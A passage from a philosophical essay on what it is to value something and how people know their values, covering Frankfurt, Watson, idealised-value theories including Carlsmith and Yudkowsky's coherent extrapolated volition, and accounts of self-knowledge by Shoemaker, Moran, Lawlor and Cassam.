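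Frankfurt's doctor is a problem for this definition. He desires to desire the drug, so on a simple reading he values it, which seems wrong. A defender of Lewis could exclude wishes that serve some further purpose, such as understanding patients. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* lists several other accounts of valuing, including the view that to value something is to judge it good and the view that valuing combines such a judgement with motivation. On either view, the doctor doesn't value the drug, and the addict's wish to be free of his craving is a result of what he values rather than the valuing itself.

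Humeans who think that people's reasons for acting come from their desires face a different difficulty. Hubin's *Desires, Whims and Values* discusses "alien desires," which a person has but does not identify with. If every desire supplies a reason, an addict who wishes he didn't want a drug still has some reason to take it. Humeans can avoid this by saying that reasons come only from what a person values. But then, as Hubin points out, nobody has a reason to act on an innocent whim. Someone who suddenly fancies an ice cream surely has some reason to buy one, even if she has never wondered whether she wants to want it.

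### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, his own essay in the collection, Gary Watson asks what gives second-order volitions their special standing. He argues that they are simply desires, so adding them to a conflict just adds more competing desires. Suppose the addict wants to be free of his craving but also wants to remain the sort of man who lives for pleasure. If he didn't care which of these wishes prevailed, he would be a wanton about his second-order volitions, and moving up to a third level would raise the same question.

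Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and replied that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, and no further question remains. This sounds to Watson like an arbitrary refusal to go on. He adds that if commitment is what matters, the levels may be irrelevant, because people usually commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires.

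Frankfurt later admitted that his idea of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure," according to Peeters in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon writes that Frankfurt's later work turned to the question of which higher-order attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. In one comparison, described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt considers a person who checks a sum repeatedly and at some point decides that it needs no more checking. This explains how the series of higher-order attitudes can stop, but a person who has finished checking may still have the wrong total. According to the same notes, Frankfurt also came to think that people can identify with a desire without approving of it. If so, a person's identifying with one desire and not another gives a critic little reason to call the rejected desire a mistake.

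Watson distinguishes what people value from what moves them. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, she would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She usually starts by asking what is most worth doing, rather than by inspecting her desires. If she decides to go home for the evening, her reasons for that decision are also her reasons for wanting her desire to go home to prevail.

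On this account a feeling can resemble a value without being one. Watson describes a woman who was brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong. She still feels a strong aversion to it, although she sees no justification for staying married. She may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about wanting one, but she doesn't value staying married. Watson adds that people can't stand back from all their values at once, because they need some values to reject the others. A critic who relies on a person's own standards can therefore question any one of that person's values, but not all of them at once.

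Watson also concedes in a note that one problem affects his account as much as Frankfurt's. In the introduction to the collection, he asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members to be content. They may well have second-order volitions and act on them. Conditioning can shape what people calmly say about the good life just as it shapes their cravings.

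### Do these preferences deserve special protection?

Preferences about one's own values seem no less open to criticism than ordinary preferences. They can rest on false beliefs or adapt to bad circumstances. For example, a woman who is not allowed to study may find her desire to study painful and wish she didn't have it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in his essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). His example is Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes that she didn't. Carlsmith asks why this higher-order wish should win, since both are just desires. Most people will side with the wish, but we can test their reason by reversing the case. Suppose Harriet bullies her co-worker, feels pity for him, and wishes she were harder. Few people would now side with the higher-order wish, which shows that they sided with it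 before because it was kinder.

A better argument for letting such wishes guide other people's help is that the person has said which of his desires to support. If an addict asks his sister to keep his money until Monday, she can do so without deciding for herself whether drugs are bad. But her authority comes from his request. If he demands the money back on Saturday night and says he has changed his mind about wanting to quit, he has expressed a new second-order volition, and the level of the wish no longer settles what she should do. She may still keep the money because he was sober when he asked her to, or because she can see that the drug is killing him. Neither reason depends on whether his wish was about a desire or about the drug itself.

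### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. When he meets two armed men looking for runaways, he can't do it. He tells them the man on the raft is white, and lets them think there is smallpox on board so that they stay away. Afterwards he feels ashamed of his weakness.

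Huck wants to protect his friend Jim, but he wishes he had the courage to turn him in. By Frankfurt's test, the desire to betray Jim is therefore more truly Huck's own. Watson's test seems to give the same result, since Huck, if asked calmly, would say that decent people return property to its owner. In their 1999 paper *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that Huck deserves praise for protecting Jim, although he acts against his own judgement. On their account, people deserve more credit or blame for an action when the attitudes behind it are well integrated with the rest of their personality, whether or not they endorse those attitudes.

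A defender of Frankfurt could reply that Huck isn't wholehearted about turning Jim in. He soon reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned him in, and decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest. But even if Huck regretted his mercy for the rest of his life and never doubted that he should have reported Jim, his mercy would still be better than the value he endorsed.

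Huck's choice to help Jim was better by our standards, but Huck failed by his own, and a critic who claims only to apply a person's own standards can consistently say so. The critic can't claim, however, that people who follow such criticism will end up with better values, because Jim would have gone back into slavery if Huck had followed it.

### Experiments on the "true self"

Most readers feel that the real Huck is the boy who protected Jim, and most also feel that the real addict is the one who wants to quit. If the feeling about the addict is evidence that people's real values are the ones they endorse, the feeling about Huck should be evidence against it. Experiments by the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggest another explanation, that observers see whatever they approve of in a person as that person's true self.

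The 2014 paper *Value Judgments and the True Self* reported three studies. In the first, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed for better or worse, and judged how far the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. They were more likely to see the true self in a change for the better. That result alone could reflect accurate judgement, since most people may have decent motives underneath their bad habits. The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently, and each group tended to see the true self in the behaviour that matched its own values. This is much harder to explain as insight into other people, because both groups read the same descriptions.

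The third study varied whether the behaviour came from a belief or a feeling. For example, a man may believe that homosexuality is wrong but feel attracted to men, or he may think that there is nothing wrong with it but feel averse to it. The researchers found that observers' tendency to see the true self as good did not depend on whether a belief or a feeling was involved. If observers identified the true self with considered belief, as a rough version of Frankfurt's or Watson's theory would suggest, they should have favoured the belief in both cases.

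These studies measured what observers say about brief descriptions of strangers, so they can't show what anybody's real values are. But they weaken one common argument for treating endorsed values as the real ones. Philosophers often support that idea with examples in which the endorsed desire is also the one that readers admire, such as the wish to give up drugs. The experiments suggest that readers would react in much the same way if the person disowned the admirable desire. They also suggest that an official or relative who overrules what a person says in the name of what he "really" values may be describing her own values without realising it.

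### What people would value if they knew more

Another way to criticise people by their own standards is to appeal to their idealised values, the ones they would hold if they knew more or thought better. The philosopher Richard Brandt developed an influential version of this approach in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. He asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind, without pressure, praise or blame from anyone else. Brandt considered a desire irrational if this process would remove it.

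In papers published in 1986, Peter Railton changed the question slightly, asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Railton's change matters because a fully informed person has different needs from the actual one. She has no use for a guidebook, for example, but could still want her ignorant self to buy one.

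Cases like Lonnie's make full information look like a modest extension of Hume, who allowed that people can be wrong about means. Carlsmith thinks much of its appeal comes from such cases. He describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is an unconscious robot. Alfred is mistaken about what his actions achieve. Denny, in another of Carlsmith's cases, has no false belief. He is about to buy a grand piano, and he knows the $10,000 could save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. He would give it away if he imagined those lives more vividly. To say that he is making a mistake, we have to decide that vivid imagination improves his judgement, and perhaps also that he should spend longer imagining the children than the music.

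The idea of full information may also be hard to make sense of. David Sobel argued in a 1994 paper that a fully informed adviser would need to know what each possible life is like for the person who lives it. One of his examples is life in an Amish community for someone who has known nothing else. An adviser who already knows about other ways of living can't experience that life as its members do. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has to recover all the memories at the end, and it isn't clear that one mind could hold them all at once and compare them fairly.

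Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. What a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, so an adviser would have to appreciate the lives of shy, bold, devout and irreverent people. Rosati doubted that a single point of view could combine all these perspectives. Even if one could, the adviser might differ so much from the actual person that the adviser's preferences would have no obvious authority over them.

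### Enoch's question

In his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that values depend on people's attitudes should want to improve, or "idealise", those attitudes first. We have a good reason to idealise when we want to know the time. We trust someone with an accurate watch and good eyesight because she is more likely to be right about the time, which does not depend on what she thinks. A subjectivist, who thinks that attitudes make things valuable, can't give that reason because she believes there is no independent truth about value for a better-informed person to discover.

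She could say that idealising gives more plausible results, since without it she would have to say that milk is good for Lonnie. But then she seems to be adjusting the conditions until they produce the answers she already accepts. Sobel later gave a better reply. If attitudes determine what is good for a person, they should be attitudes to the thing itself, but Lonnie's craving is for milk as he wrongly imagines it. More accurate information lets his preferences respond to what milk would really do to him.

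Sobel's reply justifies giving people information about their options, but it does not obviously justify making them calmer, more empathetic or more consistent, which many theories of idealised values also do. Carlsmith offers another reason for full information, which is that a person who has it has nothing left to learn from the world before deciding. But he doubts that this helps as much as people hope. If Hume was right that we can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts, then we can't do so even if we know every fact.

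### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, applied the idea to all of humanity in his 2004 document *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he considered what goal the builders of a very powerful AI should give it. He thought the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It should then act where these extrapolated wishes agree, rather than follow its builders' moral views or obey people's current wishes.

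Yudkowsky did not want the AI to take requests literally. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred gives him box B. Yudkowsky recognised that most extrapolation would be far less straightforward and listed ways it could go wrong. The outcome might be hard to predict, people's wishes might contradict one another, or the final wishes might be so remote that the people who started the process could hardly understand them.

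Yudkowsky's formula includes both of this section's methods, since it covers what people would want if they knew more and who they wish they were. Under the formula, the AI should also extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated," which lets people's own views govern the procedure. Carlsmith's main criticisms concern that step.

### Carlsmith's case against a single idealised self

Carlsmith is sympathetic to the theory he criticises, which he calls idealising subjectivism. On this theory, something is valuable for a person if and only if, *and because*, she would have certain favourable attitudes to it after some idealising procedure. The word "because" distinguishes the theory from the view that values are objective. Someone who holds that view could agree that well-informed people want good things, but would say they want them because they recognise what is already good.

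Carlsmith begins with a robot whose programmers have written its goal, making paperclips, in a particular place in its code. We could make this robot as clever as we liked and check that its goal hadn't changed. But we wouldn't need to idealise it to find out what it values, because we could read the code. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such place in their heads. Their desires, habits and judgements form a tangle, and an idealising procedure is supposed to turn the tangle into a definite set of values. According to the theory, a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, so we can't test the procedure by asking whether it preserves them.

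Different ways of making a person's values consistent may produce different values. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is all right to buy a suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These judgements conflict, so he must give up at least one. Giovanni would give up the last and conclude that there must be a difference. Someone who cared more about simple principles might keep it and conclude that buying the suit is wrong too. Philosophers call the goal of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, a state in which general principles and judgements about particular cases fit together. But people can reach it in several ways, depending on how much weight they give to simplicity and to their intuitions.

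In science, we can defend a preference for simple theories by showing that they tend to be true. We can't do that here, because on this theory there is no truth about Giovanni's values until the procedure has finished. So whoever decides how much simplicity should count also partly decides whether he may buy the suit.

The order in which people learn things may also affect their values. Someone might meet a partner who loves the Stoics, start reading Seneca, and end up with values he would not otherwise have had. Carlsmith suspects that the order could affect the values even of people who eventually learn everything. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book has to decide whether her idealised self would have read it. She can predict that she would later say it had improved her understanding, but that doesn't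 tell her whether to read it.

The problem gets worse as the idealised self becomes more powerful. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light among tiny machines. This being can't explain the appeal. It can say only that the patterns are a little like happiness and probably aren't conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, and the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. The being may have discovered something precious, or it may have become an alien that started out as him.

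Carlsmith objects to letting each person's present views decide which procedure to use, because people are often as divided about procedures as about anything else. Telling them to resolve the conflict by their preferred method is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by using the best voting system.

He also argues that this response gives views about procedure unjustified authority. Suppose a woman accepts a method of reflection and then learns that it would lead her to stop caring about her friends. She might give up her friends, or she might conclude that the method is flawed. We would ordinarily think the second response sensible. But if her present views about procedure determine what is valuable for her, her love for her friends can never be a reason to reject the method, even when the method requires her to give them up. It is hard to see why her views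 about procedure should have this advantage, since they are attitudes of hers like any others. This is Watson's objection again, applied to methods instead of desires.

Carlsmith admits that the second objection may be surmountable, and he thinks there is more to say in favour of giving consistency a special role. He adds, though, that people can be wrong about procedures. Some would choose to fix their beliefs early and never learn anything that might disturb them. Replying that they would choose differently if they were better informed is circular, because it appeals to their idealised views about how to idealise them. Requiring the idealised self to approve of the procedure that produced it is not enough either, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

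### Convergence and small steps

One hopeful reply is that almost any reasonable procedure may lead a given person to roughly the same values. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible, but nobody knows whether it is true. He also points out that partial agreement could be useful. If all the plausible versions of him reject something, he has a good reason to think it would be a mistake for him, even if they disagree about much else. For example, hardly any version of him that he can take seriously would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats.

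A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed a more practical reply. The commenter agreed that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thought it a useful rule of thumb for people who are poorly placed to work out the answer directly. They should take small steps, approving each before taking the next, rather than jump to a distant, perfected self. A tired man can sleep before deciding. People who are busy avoiding a catastrophe can deal with it first and leave the deeper questions to their future selves in safer times. At each stage they hand over to a later self whom they understand and have reason to trust a little more than their present one, including about what the next step should be.

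This avoids the worst problems with the galaxy-sized brain, because the person can stop when the next step looks wrong. Someone could still reach a terrible place through small changes that each looked fine at the time. The reader also conceded that even the simplest steps involve value judgements, since they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. He or she further conceded that the method becomes less useful once people have fixed the obvious problems. Carlsmith found the proposal reasonable. It supports using idealised values as advice, and his objections mainly concern treating them as the final standard.

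Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose which advisers to trust, and that their choices partly create their values. He mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. This is a relief for the friend, but it weakens idealisation as a way of criticising values. By the same reasoning, a cruel man may reject a kind idealised self, so telling him what he would value if he knew more gives him no reason to change unless he already wants to listen.

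## Philosophical accounts of how people know what they value

Criticising people by their own standards requires finding out what those standards are, usually by asking them. Philosophers disagree about what people are doing when they answer. The person may be reporting something they already know, putting a vague feeling into words, deciding what is worth caring about, or working out what lies behind their own thoughts. Each can go wrong in a different way, so it matters which one the person was doing.

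Most philosophical work on self-knowledge concerns beliefs and desires. Values are usually broader and last longer, so an account that explains how people know they want a glass of water may not explain how they know they value their family or equality.

### Shoemaker on knowing by having

Sydney Shoemaker argued that rational people know their beliefs and desires simply by having them. On his account, a rational person who understands the word "believe" will say yes to "Do you believe that it's snowing?" whenever she would say yes to "Is it snowing?", without having to examine her mind. Krista Lawlor quotes his parallel test for desire in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009). A rational person who wants X will normally say yes to "Shall I give you X?" If she also understands what wanting is, she will say yes to "Do you want X?"

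Shoemaker's main argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns an imaginary person who is rational but "self-blind," meaning that she cannot recognise her own mental states. She would say things like "it's snowing but I don't believe that it is." She could not cooperate with other people because she could not tell them what she thinks. She would watch herself take an aspirin without grasping that she was in pain. Shoemaker thinks no rational person could be like this because, in a rational creature with the right concepts, having a belief partly consists in believing that one has it.

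On this account, a sincere person can misreport a desire only if she lacks the concept or is not fully rational. Critics doubt that such a demanding idea of rationality fits real people. The philosopher Amy Kind adds that even if rational people can always know their own minds, the argument doesn't show how they do it.

The test for desire is also weaker than the test for belief. Shoemaker once wrote that he could find no formula for answering "Tell me some of your desires" that matched his formula for beliefs, which is to name some things that are true. The difficulty is greater with values. "Shall I give you a coffee?" is a good test of whether someone wants coffee, but it is hard to think of an offer that would test whether she values honesty.

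### Taylor on putting feelings into words

Charles Taylor holds that people partly make their emotions by interpreting them, and he ties desires closely to emotions. A man who is ashamed wants to hide. If he thinks further, he may say that he wants his pride back, which makes sense only to someone who understands shame, dignity and respect. On Taylor's view, the new description changes what the man feels only if he comes to see and feel that it is right.

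Quassim Cassam discusses another of Taylor's examples in "Knowing Yourself", a chapter of his 2014 book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*. Someone feels remorse for something she did but can't say what was wrong with it. If she thinks it over and decides she did nothing wrong, the remorse may disappear.

Naming a value could also help form it. A woman who is restless at work might tell a friend that she values independence, and from then on understand her restlessness as a longing for it. If she had said "ambition," she might have become a different person. She can still be wrong if the word doesn't fit what she feels. But nobody can check her answer against a fully formed value she held before she spoke, because there may not have been one.

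Cassam accepts much of this but denies that it makes self-knowledge independent of evidence. The woman's thought that she did something wrong is part of what makes her feeling remorse rather than embarrassment, and it is also her evidence that the feeling is remorse. A person can therefore shape an attitude and still have to work out which attitude it is.

### Moran on making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that people ordinarily answer questions about their attitudes by making up their minds. He builds on Gareth Evans's remark that if somebody asks you whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider world politics, not your own psychology. Moran extends this to other attitudes. Someone who wonders whether she fears unemployment asks whether unemployment is something to fear, and someone who wonders whether she wants a thing asks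 whether it is worth wanting.

Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, distinguishes between discovering a desire that has been moving him and working out what to desire. In his example, he wonders how to handle a situation with a friend and concludes that on balance he doesn't want to tell the friend what a reader said about his manuscript. He writes that "the conclusion I reach is my desire," so he doesn't have to take a further step to acquire it.

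He therefore has authority over the desire because he decides it, much as a novelist can say that her heroine will survive without needing evidence for it. Moran contrasts this with learning about an attitude as an observer would. For example, a therapist may convince a woman that she wants revenge. If she sees no reason for revenge, she may know that she wants it, but much as she would know it about somebody else.

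Moran denies that people are infallible about themselves. They can fail to make up their minds, or reach a conclusion that their feelings don't follow. A smoker who needs outside help to change an attitude has to wait and see whether the help works, so he cannot yet speak about that attitude with the authority of its author. Moran also grants that some attitudes may not respond to deliberation, and that people have no such authority over those. So if a man cannot reason himself out of caring about status, then on Moran's account his word about how much he cares has no special standing.

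### Living up to what one says

Victoria McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, also thinks people form their own attitudes, but argues that deliberation is often only the start of this process. Reaching a conclusion takes a moment, whereas a belief or a desire is a complex set of dispositions to think, speak, feel and act. A trainee pilot, for example, knows she should trust her instruments over her bodily sense of how the plane is moving. Under stress she may still follow her bodily sense, so she relies on warning buzzers and an attentive co-pilot.

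Moran treats such aids as a sign that something has gone wrong in a person's relation to her own attitude. McGeer thinks they can be admirable, and takes an example from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. The vicar, Camden Farebrother, has resolved to help Fred Vincy, who loves the same woman as he does. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances with her. Farebrother tells Fred about the temptation, which makes it harder to give in to.

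McGeer holds that describing one's own attitudes is partly a commitment. A woman who says she values loyalty commits herself to behaving loyally, and to explaining herself or apologising when she doesn't. If she succeeds, her statement becomes true partly through her own efforts.

But people may sincerely form an attitude and still describe themselves inaccurately. Lawlor (2003), in *Elusive reasons*, uses findings from social psychology to argue that someone can form an attitude herself but lack authority when she reports it. Suppose a woman considers the reasons for living in the country, finds them convincing, and says she wants to live there. She means it, and she reached the conclusion herself. But her statement came from the reasons she could put into words, while something else governs her choices, and for the next year she looks only at flats in the city.

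Lawlor concludes that self-reports have authority partly because they reliably express the attitudes that govern people's later choices and behaviour. If so, authority is less separate from accuracy than Moran would like. The weight that others should give the woman's description of herself depends on how well her past descriptions have matched her behaviour, even though her say over where she lives does not.

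### Katherine and the second child

In a later paper, Lawlor offers a rival to all of these accounts. She argues that people often find out what they want by inference, mostly from evidence inside their heads. Her example is Katherine, a young mother who is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her mind. Katherine is startled and can't tell whether this is a decision, a question or a stray thought.

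While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, Katherine notices herself lingering over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries out an answer, "I think I want another," and waits to see whether it keeps seeming right. It may not, because she has felt wistful about her son's growing up for months, and these feelings may be part of that wistfulness.

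She then prompts herself by asking why she keeps thinking about this, replaying the scenes she has imagined and filling in the details. She may notice that the imagined baby is always just like the son she already has, and that she wishes she could freeze him in time. This suggests that she wants to have her son all over again more than she wants a second child.

If she does want another child, two signs will tend to show it. The desire will explain why her mind keeps returning to these scenes, and once she has acknowledged it, she will feel hope or excitement and move from asking whether she wants a baby to asking how they might manage it.

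Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation. Katherine is asking what makes her imagine a newborn, rather than looking for a good reason to imagine one. She is like a doctor asking what is causing a cough, and she can also misdiagnose. Lawlor warns that feeling at ease with an answer doesn't prove it right, since some people find uncertainty so unpleasant that they cling to the first answer they think of. Others never settle, because some more complicated desire could always explain the same feelings. People may also test an answer by living with it for a while, as Katherine might by keeping the old baby clothes just in case, without yet being sure.

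Shoemaker's test does not help her much. If someone could ask her "Shall I give you another child?", she would not simply know the answer. She would have to pay attention to what the question made her think and feel, which is the process Lawlor describes.

The usual objection is that people seem to just know what they desire, without inferring it. Lawlor agrees that it seems this way with thirst or a headache, but suggests that in some other cases people infer so quickly that they don't notice. For example, someone who feels restless and pictures a path through the woods may say that she "just knows" she wants to go for a run. This suggestion is hard to test, but Lawlor doesn't need it for Katherine, who is plainly searching for an answer.

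### When judging and wanting come apart

Lawlor objects that Moran merges the question of what a person wants with the question of what to want. Katherine could disregard money, her age and her mother's expectations, and still ask whether she wants another child. She could find that she does and decide against having one. She could also be trying for a baby because it seems the right thing to do, and realise that she doesn't want one.

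In *Knowing Our Desires*, Lauren Ashwell uses two more everyday cases to argue against the view, which she finds in Alex Byrne and Jordi Fernández, that people know their desires by judging what is valuable. In the first, she lies on the couch and judges that exercise is valuable, since her doctor, her friends and the *New York Times* all tell her so, yet she knows that she doesn't want to do any. In the second, she wants another drink while judging that it would be a bad idea. Byrne can reply that the drinker still sees some value in another drink. But if seeing some value is enough, it is harder to explain why Ashwell doesn't conclude on the couch that she wants to exercise. Burning the family photographs on a cold night also has some value, and hardly anybody wants to do it.

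Ashwell considers replacing judgements of value with appearances of value. The drink looks attractive even to someone who judges it unwise, and exercise doesn't look attractive to the woman on the couch. This explains both cases, and also why advice so often fails to produce a desire. A patient can believe her dentist that flossing is worthwhile even if it never seems worthwhile to her. But Ashwell thinks appearances aren't enough either. People can like something without feeling motivated to get it, and they can tell the difference, which seems to require attending to themselves as well as to the thing.

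These cases matter for value reports because someone who answers "health" when asked what she values may be repeating what her doctor told her. Whether that makes her answer wrong depends on what valuing is. If, as Gary Watson thinks, a person's values are what she would calmly say makes a good life, the woman on the couch does value exercise, and Moran's method suits the question. If valuing also requires her to feel drawn to exercise, she has described her opinions but not her inclinations.

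### Ice cream, socks and socialism

Schwitzgebel holds that an attitude is a whole pattern of action, feeling and thought, and that calm judgement is only one part of it. This explains why he trusts what people say about their taste in ice cream but not what they say about their central values. A preference for vanilla affects little besides what someone orders, and people have no reason to flatter themselves about it. But when a father says he puts family first, his claim covers years of conduct and feeling, and he would like it to be true.

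Schwitzgebel's fullest example is Ralph, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that men and women are equally intelligent. On the first day of term, few of the women in his class look bright to him. An excellent essay surprises him more when a woman wrote it. When he is hiring an office manager, he needs more evidence to be convinced that a woman is clever than that a man is. Schwitzgebel thinks Ralph is in between believing in equality and not believing in it, so neither description is quite right. He thinks that saying Ralph believes in equality but fails to act on it gives too much weight to what people say. Ralph has no special insight into whether he believes in equality, and his wish not to be a sexist may make him a worse judge of this than his colleagues.

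Cassam draws a similar line between trivial and substantial self-knowledge. Knowing that you believe you are wearing socks is trivial, while knowing that you are generous, in love or not a racist is substantial. Tooming and Miyazono (2023), in *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, list ten marks that Cassam gives of substantial self-knowledge, including that it takes effort and evidence, that other people can reasonably challenge it, and that it affects how a person sees herself. The difference is one of degree, and subject matter alone doesn't settle which kind a piece of self-knowledge is. Cassam usually counts knowledge of love as substantial, but a mother hardly needs to investigate whether she loves her child.

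Cassam thinks that people know their values mainly by interpreting their thoughts and feelings, as Katherine does, and not by watching what they do, as Ryle thought. The British politician Tony Benn asked in an early diary whether he was a socialist. He couldn't have settled this by checking whether he lived like one, because Friedrich Engels drank heavily and enjoyed the good things in life, and it would be hard to argue that Engels wasn't a socialist. A person can also behave impeccably towards everyone while feeling solidarity only with people of his own race.

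Cassam and Schwitzgebel agree that central values are hard to know, but each credits the person with a different advantage in knowing them. Ralph, unlike his colleagues, has direct access to his surprise at a woman's good essay. But they can compare how he treats men and women over several years, which he may never have done. What he says and what they say are evidence about different parts of the same pattern.

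Tooming and Miyazono argue that to value a friend, a person must be disposed to enjoy the friend's company and to grieve if the friend dies, and that these feelings must be strong enough and last long enough. Someone who wants to know whether she values a thing therefore has to predict how she would feel in situations she hasn't experienced. According to the psychological research they review, people usually predict correctly whether an event will please or upset them, but often misjudge how long the feeling will last.

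Tooming and Miyazono continue Katherine's story. She decides that she values having another child and gives birth to a daughter, but the contentment she expected doesn't come, and she catches herself muttering that this isn't what she wanted. They think her disappointment suggests that she valued the prospect only superficially, or never valued it at all.

### Discovering a value or changing it

Katherine's disappointment could have other explanations. Some writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want, describe how people sort through these explanations. On their view, a person's statement about her values is her current best estimate, which she revises in response to felt reward, such as enjoyment or disgust. That is why people say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but it was mostly what my parents expected."

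Their main example is a plate of escamoles. A diner enjoys them and concludes that they are good. When she is told that they are ant larvae, she feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how good they are. When she is told that they are healthy, she raises it again without any new feeling, because she already values health. Then she reflects that putting any insect in her mouth would disgust her, whatever her values were, so she gives the disgust less weight. She reasons like someone who sees a wet pavement and suspects rain, but becomes less sure after learning that the sprinklers were on.

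Critics reply that much of this isn't learning about values. A woman who expects to love a dish and finds it dull has learned about the dish. A man who worshipped fame at sixteen and finds this embarrassing at forty has changed his values rather than discovered what they were all along. Defenders of the estimate view can accept some of this. They claim that people reason as though there were real values to learn about, but they leave open when such values exist, and they allow that values can change.

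Another objection from the critics is harder to answer. Suppose a man who loves singing finds it meaningless while he is ill. He can say that the illness distorted his feelings or that he values singing only when he is well, and his feelings fit both descriptions. Defenders answer that an estimate can be useful even when all the evidence leaves some doubt. But the doubt matters when two people disagree about which of their feelings to discount, because more feelings of the same sort won't settle the disagreement.

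A case from Proust's *Remembrance of Things Past* illustrates the dispute. The narrator, Marcel, examines his feelings and concludes that he no longer loves Albertine. Then he hears that she has left, and his anguish convinces him that he was mistaken. Martha Nussbaum thinks that the anguish partly constitutes his love, and that he didn't love Albertine while he was denying it. Cassam thinks the anguish is evidence of a love that was already there. People can be jealous while denying it, and he sees no reason why love should be different. He also notes that Marcel's inference could be wrong, since people feel anguish at losing someone on whom they merely depend.

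The main way to tell a discovery from a change is to look at how the person reacted before she revised her report. If Marcel was already restless whenever Albertine was out, and invented reasons to keep her at home, his earlier conduct fits the new description better than the old one, and he has discovered a love he already had. If he was indifferent for months and the news itself stirred him, the love is probably new or newly revived. It also helps to ask how he would have felt if she had left a month earlier. His reaction to an earlier quarrel or a long absence may suggest the answer.

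Learning something new about a thing is different from discovering that one never valued it and from ceasing to value it. If Katherine expected an easy baby and had one who never sleeps, she was wrong about what a second child would be like, but her values may not have changed. If she was secretly relieved at every negative pregnancy test, her disappointment more likely shows that she never valued having a second child. If she was delighted for a year and then lost interest after a long depression, the depression may have changed her values or may be hiding them for a time. What she wrote or told friends at the time is better evidence than what she remembers now, because her present feelings will influence how she looks back.

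She may also have had no view until somebody asked. The encyclopedia's entry on self-knowledge describes this as a problem for anyone who thinks that people learn what they believe by considering the world. If you think about politics to say whether you expect a war, you may form a belief you didn't have before. You can't avoid this by promising to draw no new conclusions, because you would already have to know which conclusions were old. A person who considers what makes a life good to work out what she values has the same problem. And if her reactions were mixed throughout, as Ralph's are, there may have been no definite value to discover or change.

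### One statement on six accounts

Suppose Katherine tells her husband, "I want another child." Six months later they learn that they can't afford one, and she is relieved. The accounts differ over what she was doing when she said this and what her relief means.

| Account | What she was doing when she spoke | What her relief may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shoemaker | Expressing a desire that she knew about by having it | The desire has gone, or she was not fully rational about it |
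| Taylor | Giving a vague longing a definite shape | The words never fitted, or she now understands the longing differently |
| Moran | Deciding that another child was worth wanting | She has reconsidered, or her feelings never followed her decision |
| McGeer | Committing herself to act and feel accordingly | She has to bring her feelings into line, or explain that they have changed |
| Lawlor | Naming the likeliest cause of her thoughts and feelings | She may have named the wrong cause |
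| Schwitzgebel | Showing one part of a wider pattern | The pattern is mixed, and she may be in between |

These accounts need not all conflict, because Katherine could have meant different things by the same words. Suppose she had said, "I keep imagining a baby, so I think I want another." Her husband could treat that as evidence and remind her that the baby she imagines is always their son as a newborn. She could then withdraw the statement without owing him an apology.

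Suppose instead that they had spent the evening discussing money, their ages and the size of the flat, and she had finished by saying, "Yes, I want this." He could then reasonably treat her words as a commitment and turn down a job abroad. If she later felt relieved, she would owe him an explanation, even if she had described her feelings accurately that evening.

If months of imagining led her to her statement and she also meant him to rely on it, it gives him evidence of what she has been feeling. It also gives him some evidence of what she will do, because she will try to live up to it. How strong that evidence is depends on whether her commitments usually govern her later choices, the condition Lawlor added in 2003. The statement is weaker evidence about the past. If he wants to know whether she wanted a second child before they discussed it, her determination to stand by her answer doesn't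 help him, and he would do better to ask what she felt when her friend announced a pregnancy.

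## Experiments that compare what people say with what they choose
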